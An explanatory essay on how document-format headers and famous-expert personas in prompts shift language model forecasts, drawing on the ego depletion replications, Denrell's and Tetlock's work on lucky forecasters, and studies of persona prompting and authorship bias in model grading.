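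Suppose that 53% of a field's positive claims are true, as in the invented field with 1,000 hypotheses, but that replicators choose doubtful ones, of which only 30% are true. If a replication confirms 90% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones, 29% of the chosen claims will replicate, compared with 49% of a random sample. A model that learned the 29% figure from published replications would underestimate how often the field's other positive claims would replicate.

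The share of claims that replicate also varies between fields for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* argues that replicability depends most on the base rate of true effects. Where true effects are rare, as in the search for new drugs, few positive results will replicate even if researchers follow good practices. An article in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* estimated that tested hypotheses were less likely to be true in social psychology than in cognitive psychology, which might explain why fewer social psychology findings replicated. SCORE's sampling avoided some of this selection, but it too covered only positive claims.

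A language model continuing a document headed "replication" would therefore tend to write a smaller effect than the original, and often none. That is reasonable for famous and disputed claims, but probably too pessimistic for an ordinary finding that nobody has questioned.

### The self-control question in four forms

Psychologists long believed that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, an effect called ego depletion. In the best-known early experiment, published in 1998, hungry students told to eat radishes and not chocolate gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students allowed to eat the chocolate lasted about 19. Many positive studies followed. A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67.

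In 2016, 23 laboratories tested ego depletion on 2,141 people in a registered replication. They found an effect size of 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Some defenders of the theory replied that the task meant to drain participants' self-control had not done so properly. Kathleen Vohs, a leading researcher on ego depletion, then led a project in which 36 laboratories used other tasks. That project, published in 2021, found an effect size of 0.06.

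A model that had learned this literature well would probably answer the question as follows:

| Form of the prompt | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary journal article | A clear, significant effect |
| Registered report | Little or no effect |
| Registry entry | Two tasks, a planned sample and no result |
| Meta-analysis | About 0.6, with a narrow margin |
| Replication | About 0.05 |

The choice affects how many people an experimenter would recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study needs about 42 people in each group if the effect is 0.62 and about 4,400 if it is 0.06.

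The date of the imagined document also matters. In 2014 Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis, found strong signs of publication bias, and concluded that the true effect might be zero. A prompt for a meta-analysis that corrects for publication bias could therefore get nearly the same answer as a prompt for a replication.

In this example the prompts change the substance of the answer because the corpus contains real documents of almost every kind, and each prompt points to a different one. If nobody has studied a claim, such as that writing with their non-dominant hand for ten minutes makes people less patient drivers, the corpus contains no replication to recall. A model prompted for a registered report on that claim can draw only on general information about handwriting, patience and registered reports.

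### Substance or tone

A prompt for a careful document could affect the answer in three ways. It might change only the wording, so that the model adds a power analysis and caveats to the same estimate. It might make the model more pessimistic about every claim. Or it might help the model tell true claims from false ones, which is what the user wants.

A prompt that lowers all of a model's forecasts is easy to mistake for one that improves its judgment. If half of a set of claims replicate, a model that gives each one a 91% chance gets a Brier score of 0.42. If a registered report header lowers every forecast to 44%, the score improves to 0.25, although the model still can't tell which claims will replicate. Igoe and colleagues' instruction to start from 50% had a similar effect.

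Researchers could separate the three effects by repeating the test proposed for journal names, this time with headers for these formats. They would ask for the chance that each claim replicated and use only that number, so that cautious wording could not influence the score. For each format F they would then fit

log odds of predicted success = a_F + b_F × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. A header that lowers a_F makes the model more pessimistic about all claims equally. A header that raises b_F helps it distinguish between them. If neither changes, the header has affected only the tone.

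The test needs one more condition, in which researchers ask a plain question and add that about half of such claims fail. If that sentence helps as much as the registered report header does, the header only supplied a base rate, which the user could have stated directly. The test should also include well-established claims that nobody has formally replicated. If the header makes the model doubt those too, the model is imitating the usual conclusion of such documents.

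### Supplying real documents

Users can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the model an actual registry entry or replication report to read. In a study of machine learning experiments, Wang and colleagues showed that records of past results can greatly improve a model's predictions. Chauhan proposes a database of failures, as yet untested, in which each record would state the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size and margin of error, and link to the original plan.

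Chauhan uses ego depletion to show what can go wrong without such records. An AI system that searches for ways to improve self-control, and finds only the older literature, will retrieve a coherent set of positive studies and reviews. Without making anything up, it can then write a plausible, well-referenced research proposal for an effect that large replications failed to find.

Adding null results to a database won't help if the search doesn't find them. Search software usually returns the texts most similar to the question, and a question phrased as a claim tends to resemble the abstracts that support it. Authors also often leave negative findings out of their titles and abstracts. Searching a registry for every trial of a treatment, whatever the trial concluded, should reduce this problem.

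The model also needs the reason a study failed. Lee suggests sorting failures into flawed studies, sound studies that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which. The dispute over the 2016 replication was about which of these had happened, since a task that doesn't tire anyone can't show whether tiredness matters.

A model also cannot simply average the documents it receives. Weighting the 2010 meta-analysis and the 2016 replication by their stated precision, as meta-analysts do, would give an effect of about 0.5. The meta-analysis would count nearly five times as much as the replication, because its margin of error does not account for the studies missing from it.

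## Prompting for renowned experts

Some prompts ask a model to write as a particular person, such as Albert Einstein, Warren Buffett assessing a company, or an economist who foresaw the last financial crisis. People who have been right before should be right more often than a random writer, so a good imitation of them should be too. This assumes that people become famous for being reliable, and that a model can imitate whatever made them reliable.

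### Ten correct guesses

Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one will. Someone writes a biography of that person, describing her early interest in coins and her daily habits, but nobody writes about the other 999. A language model prompted to write as her will confidently predict the eleventh flip and be right half the time.

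A reputation is more informative if some people have real skill. Suppose ten of the 1,000 can call each flip correctly 70% of the time. On average, 0.28 skilled people and 0.97 guessers will get all ten flips right. A perfect score raises the chance that someone is skilled from 1% to about 23%. Someone with a perfect score will call the next flip correctly about 55% of the time, which is better than the roughly 50% expected from a person chosen at random but far below their 100% record.

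### People who foresee rare events

The people who make the most impressive predictions of rare events may be less accurate on average, over many forecasts, than everyone else. Denrell and Fang derived this result from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a country's growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each year, two forecasters receive a signal equal to the true growth plus noise with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the signal, because half of its variation is noise. One forecaster halves the signal, and the other uses the full signal as the forecast. Growth at least 2 points above average counts as a boom, which happens in about 23 of every 1,000 years.

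| Over 1,000 years | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Booms predicted | 2 | 79 |
| Booms correctly predicted | 1.4 | 14 |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many booms, but she also predicts more than 60 that never come, and her average squared error is twice as large. Someone who counted only correct predictions would choose her even though she is less accurate.

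FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes the *Boston Globe*'s description of the study's design. Every six months, the *Wall Street Journal* asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and called an outcome extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst overall record. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that this analyst foresaw six unusual events but missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

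Denrell also describes an economist, Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, but people are much more likely to retell the story of the jeans than the rankings.

The trading website Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period for such a study. It covers at most seven rounds of the survey, and a few surprises in the economy could have decided who looked good. Forecasters may also have reasons other than poor judgment for making bold forecasts. Denrell says he chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce found that independent forecasters on the newspaper's panel made more radical predictions about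 interest and exchange rates than those at financial institutions. Bold calls may attract clients. If so, some of these forecasters were bold on purpose, but their published forecasts would mislead a model just as much.

### When a perfect record is less impressive

Early luck can also lead to later success, for instance when a profitable year gives a company money to expand. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that in such settings the very best performers may be less skilled than those just below them.

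Suppose half of all business people are skilled and win a contest 70% of the time, while the rest win 30% of the time. Half of each group work in steady markets with ten separate contests. The others work in runaway markets, where whoever wins the first contest also wins the other nine. Of the people with eight wins out of ten, over 99% are skilled. Of those with ten wins, only 71% are, because nearly all of them came from runaway markets, where one lucky win was enough to get all ten.

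Thinkers50's *The winner shouldn’t take it all* points out that better performance usually does mean more skill in the middle of the range. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar pattern in another model, where the average skill of those who survive repeated selection first rises and then falls. These models show that the pattern can occur, but how often it does depends on how much early luck matters in each profession. If the pattern is common among investors, a prompt for "an experienced fund manager with good results" might work better than one for "the greatest investor of all time".

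### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known study of whether famous experts forecast well. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected their predictions on 82,361 questions. Participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, according to jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*. The project lasted almost 20 years. Tetlock collected the forecasts before the events, so he could count the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

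The experts did only slightly better than chance on average, and their qualifications and experience made almost no difference. Those with the most dramatic views did especially badly. Tetlock reports in *The problem with punditry* that optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

Tetlock found that experts with one big theory, whom he calls hedgehogs, made more mistakes than the more flexible "foxes" but received more attention. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes his conclusion that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. In a passage from Tetlock's book reproduced in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who weighed arguments on both sides were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and received less attention (0.28). Tetlock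 adds that the influence probably runs both ways, since confident experts are more quotable and may seek more publicity.

These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation, and it links fame to a style of thinking rather than directly to accuracy. An article from Marquette Law School makes the much stronger claim that fame was the only consistent predictor of how well the experts did, with the more famous doing worse. A model trained on retellings like this could learn to distrust famous experts too much. Tetlock's questions were also about politics and economics, often years ahead, so his results are weak evidence about famous surgeons or engineers.

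### Which authors and predictions survive

Even when an expert has made many forecasts, a corpus may contain only the memorable ones. The public stops reading most authors. The literary historian Franco Moretti estimated in 2000 that even a generous list of 200 nineteenth-century British novels still read today would be only about 0.5% of those published. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that, among recent authors who reach the *New York Times* bestseller list, the top 1% stay on it more than 25 times as long as the median author.

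Digital libraries have scanned many forgotten books, so a corpus may include some of the other 99.5%. But a forgotten novel appears perhaps once, while a famous one also appears in new editions, reviews, study guides and quotations. A prompt for "a great Victorian novelist" therefore draws mostly on a few writers whom later readers chose. That is fine for someone who wants good prose, but more of a problem for someone who wants to know what a typical Victorian writer believed, or whether the admired thinkers of the time were right more often than their rivals.

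Selection also happens before anyone records a prediction. *Three reasons expert predictions are often wrong* (2009) points out that an expert who concludes that things will go on as before is unlikely to be invited onto a talk show. Later, journalists and biographers repeat the predictions that came true. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs would be over-represented in any list of the most far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years, although foxes would be more accurate on average.

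The economist Nouriel Roubini is known for a 2006 speech warning of the collapse in American housing. FT Alphaville praises the speech's reasoning and argues that the speech would have been useful even if he had been wrong about how bad the recession would be. So a famous correct forecast may come with a good argument, and a model can learn from that argument however accurate the forecaster is on average. But FT Alphaville mentions that Roubini later used the "40 per cent rule", by which forecasters give a dramatic event a 40% chance so that they can say they warned everyone if it happens and thought it unlikely if it doesn't.

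Some failed predictions survive, usually because they make a good story. Denrell gives the example of people who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed. Their forecasts were probably sensible, since most new musicians fail, but people later dug them up to mock them. The record can therefore make careful forecasters look foolish, as well as making lucky ones look wise. It also contains sayings that famous people never said. A model imitating Einstein might well define insanity as doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results, because many websites credit him with that definition, though nobody has found it in his writings.

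### Style, opinions and skill

A model prompted to write as Warren Buffett can easily copy his style, because he wrote long letters to shareholders for decades. It can also repeat opinions he recorded, such as that gold is a poor investment. But he may have recorded no opinion on a company that listed its shares last month, in which case the model has to assess the company with its own abilities and present the assessment in Buffett's voice. The letters also lack some of what made Buffett successful, such as his access to deals that sellers offered to few others.

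Researchers have mostly tested personas that name a profession rather than a famous person. In an early study in 2023, Aobo Kong and colleagues gave ChatGPT roles such as an excellent maths teacher. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on joining the last letters of words. They suggested that playing a role led the model to work through problems step by step. If so, the role drew out an ability the model already had, and a user could instead have asked for the steps directly.

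Later that year, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement over a prompt with no role. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, and notes that the results of studies on demographic personas depended heavily on wording and evaluation method.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona sometimes cut performance by almost 30 percentage points. This is a particular concern for prompts that name a celebrity, because a famous name has many associations that are irrelevant to the question, such as nationality, period and manner of speaking.

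*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compares two kinds of task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject groups, with the shortest persona doing the least damage. On MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended answers out of ten, the results of a long persona varied by category:

| MT-Bench category | Change in score |
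|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and technology | +0.60 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Scores also rose for writing, role play and reasoning. According to the paper, scores fell on tasks that rely on knowledge and skills from the original training on documents, which the extra instructions can disrupt. That explanation fits the multiple-choice results, but it fits the MT-Bench results less well, since science questions also need remembered facts. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so a change of 0.1 or 0.2 means very little. The model that graded the answers may also have given higher scores to an expert tone.

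None of these tasks shows whether a model gains a particular person's judgment. Researchers could test this with questions whose answers became known only after the model was trained. They would ask the model each question as a famous forecaster, as an obscure forecaster with a better record, and with no name in the prompt. As in the proposed test of document formats, they would compare only the probabilities. If the famous name made the forecasts more extreme but no more accurate, the model would be copying that forecaster's manner. If both names improved the forecasts equally, the benefit would probably come from asking for a forecaster of any kind.

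### Famous names on other people's work

An author's name can also change how a model judges a text. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) asked four models to rate scientific abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including clarity, originality and grammar. The abstracts came from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology, and were newer than the models. In one experiment, the models rated 200 abstracts from each field, first without an author's name and then with a randomly chosen name from a list of 20 famous researchers in the field as first author. Two other experiments, with 100 abstracts per field, added an invented CV that made the author look distinguished or undistinguished.

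The undistinguished CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering scores across much of the experiment. Famous names raised scores less consistently, and distinguished CVs had the smallest effect. Llama 3 70B, a large model, showed a pronounced bias towards famous authors in mathematics, physics and biology, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also biased towards them. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may encode more information about who is famous, but say the cause is not yet clear.

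The design makes the size of these effects hard to judge. Many abstracts had already received top marks, so a famous name couldn't raise their scores. For the detailed analysis, Sajeva and Merialdo therefore looked for increases only in the lowest-scoring tenth and for decreases only in the highest-scoring tenth. If they chose these groups by the initial scores, the winner's curse would produce some of the changes. Abstracts with unusually low scores tend to score higher the second time, even if the prompt changes only in an irrelevant way.

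The distinguished CVs provide a partial check, because Sajeva and Merialdo looked for that effect in the lowest tenth there too. Claude's scores did not change significantly, so this kind of rebound probably doesn't explain all of its preference for famous names. But the comparison for famous names used abstracts with no author, and an ordinary name might also have raised the scores. Adding a group of abstracts with unknown names would show whether it does.

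When one model writes an answer and another grades it, the grade may go up if the writer signs the answer with a famous name, even though the content is no better. Researchers can avoid this by removing names before grading.

### When a reputation is earned

Asking for a renowned expert makes sense in some fields. A chess player's rating comes from hundreds of games with public results, and a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Luck matters less with more results. If the 1,000 coin callers each made 100 guesses, about nine of the ten skilled people would get at least 65 right, but only about two of the 990 guessers would. Someone who got at least 65 right would have about an 84% chance of being skilled, compared with 23% for someone who got ten out of ten.

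Denrell makes a similar distinction between sprinting, where nobody reaches an Olympic final by luck, and trading shares, where luck matters much more. Forecasting company earnings is somewhere in between. Analysts find out every quarter how well they did, and those who were more accurate one year tend to be somewhat more accurate the next. Where experts earn their reputations by being repeatedly accurate, text under their names is probably better than the average text on the subject, and a prompt that steers a model towards it could improve the answer. Such a prompt could also help with settled knowledge, since a model imitating a good physicist may explain gravity more accurately than one imitating an anonymous forum post.

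Expertise in a subject doesn't always include skill at forecasting. *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better* (Pope, 2017) describes an experiment in which people earned different rewards for quickly pressing two keys. Pope and his colleagues asked 208 academics and several hundred students and other non-experts to predict which incentives would work best. The academics did fairly well, but by several measures no better than the non-experts. Academics can publish on human behaviour for years without anyone scoring their predictions of it.

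Scored records are a better way to choose a forecaster than fame, provided they cover every forecast. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues describe a project by the CXO Advisory Group that graded 6,582 predictions by 68 stock market forecasters. The ranking didn't adjust for how many predictions each forecaster had made, and some had made only a handful. A forecaster who guesses at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five, so a few people with short records could easily reach the top by luck. The graders could also score only the predictions that forecasters had chosen to make public.

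Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by giving many people the same questions and recording their answers in advance. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and colleagues ran a team in a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. After each year they named the most accurate 2% of their volunteers superforecasters, and most of them stayed well ahead of the others the following year. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says political experts are good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not very good at forecasting. The superforecasters' results suggest that some people can forecast political events, and his earlier study suggests that credentials and fame are poor ways to find them.

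A model could use these records if the prompt contained several people's forecasts on a new question along with their past scores. It could give more weight to the better forecasters, though a simple formula might do this just as well. Developers could also train a model on superforecasters' written explanations, which cover failed forecasts as well as successful ones, and see whether it learns their methods. Telling a model to answer as a superforecaster provides neither the forecasts nor the explanations. Superforecasters were also accurate partly because they looked up recent news and revised their estimates as it changed, and the instruction alone doesn't enable a model to do that.
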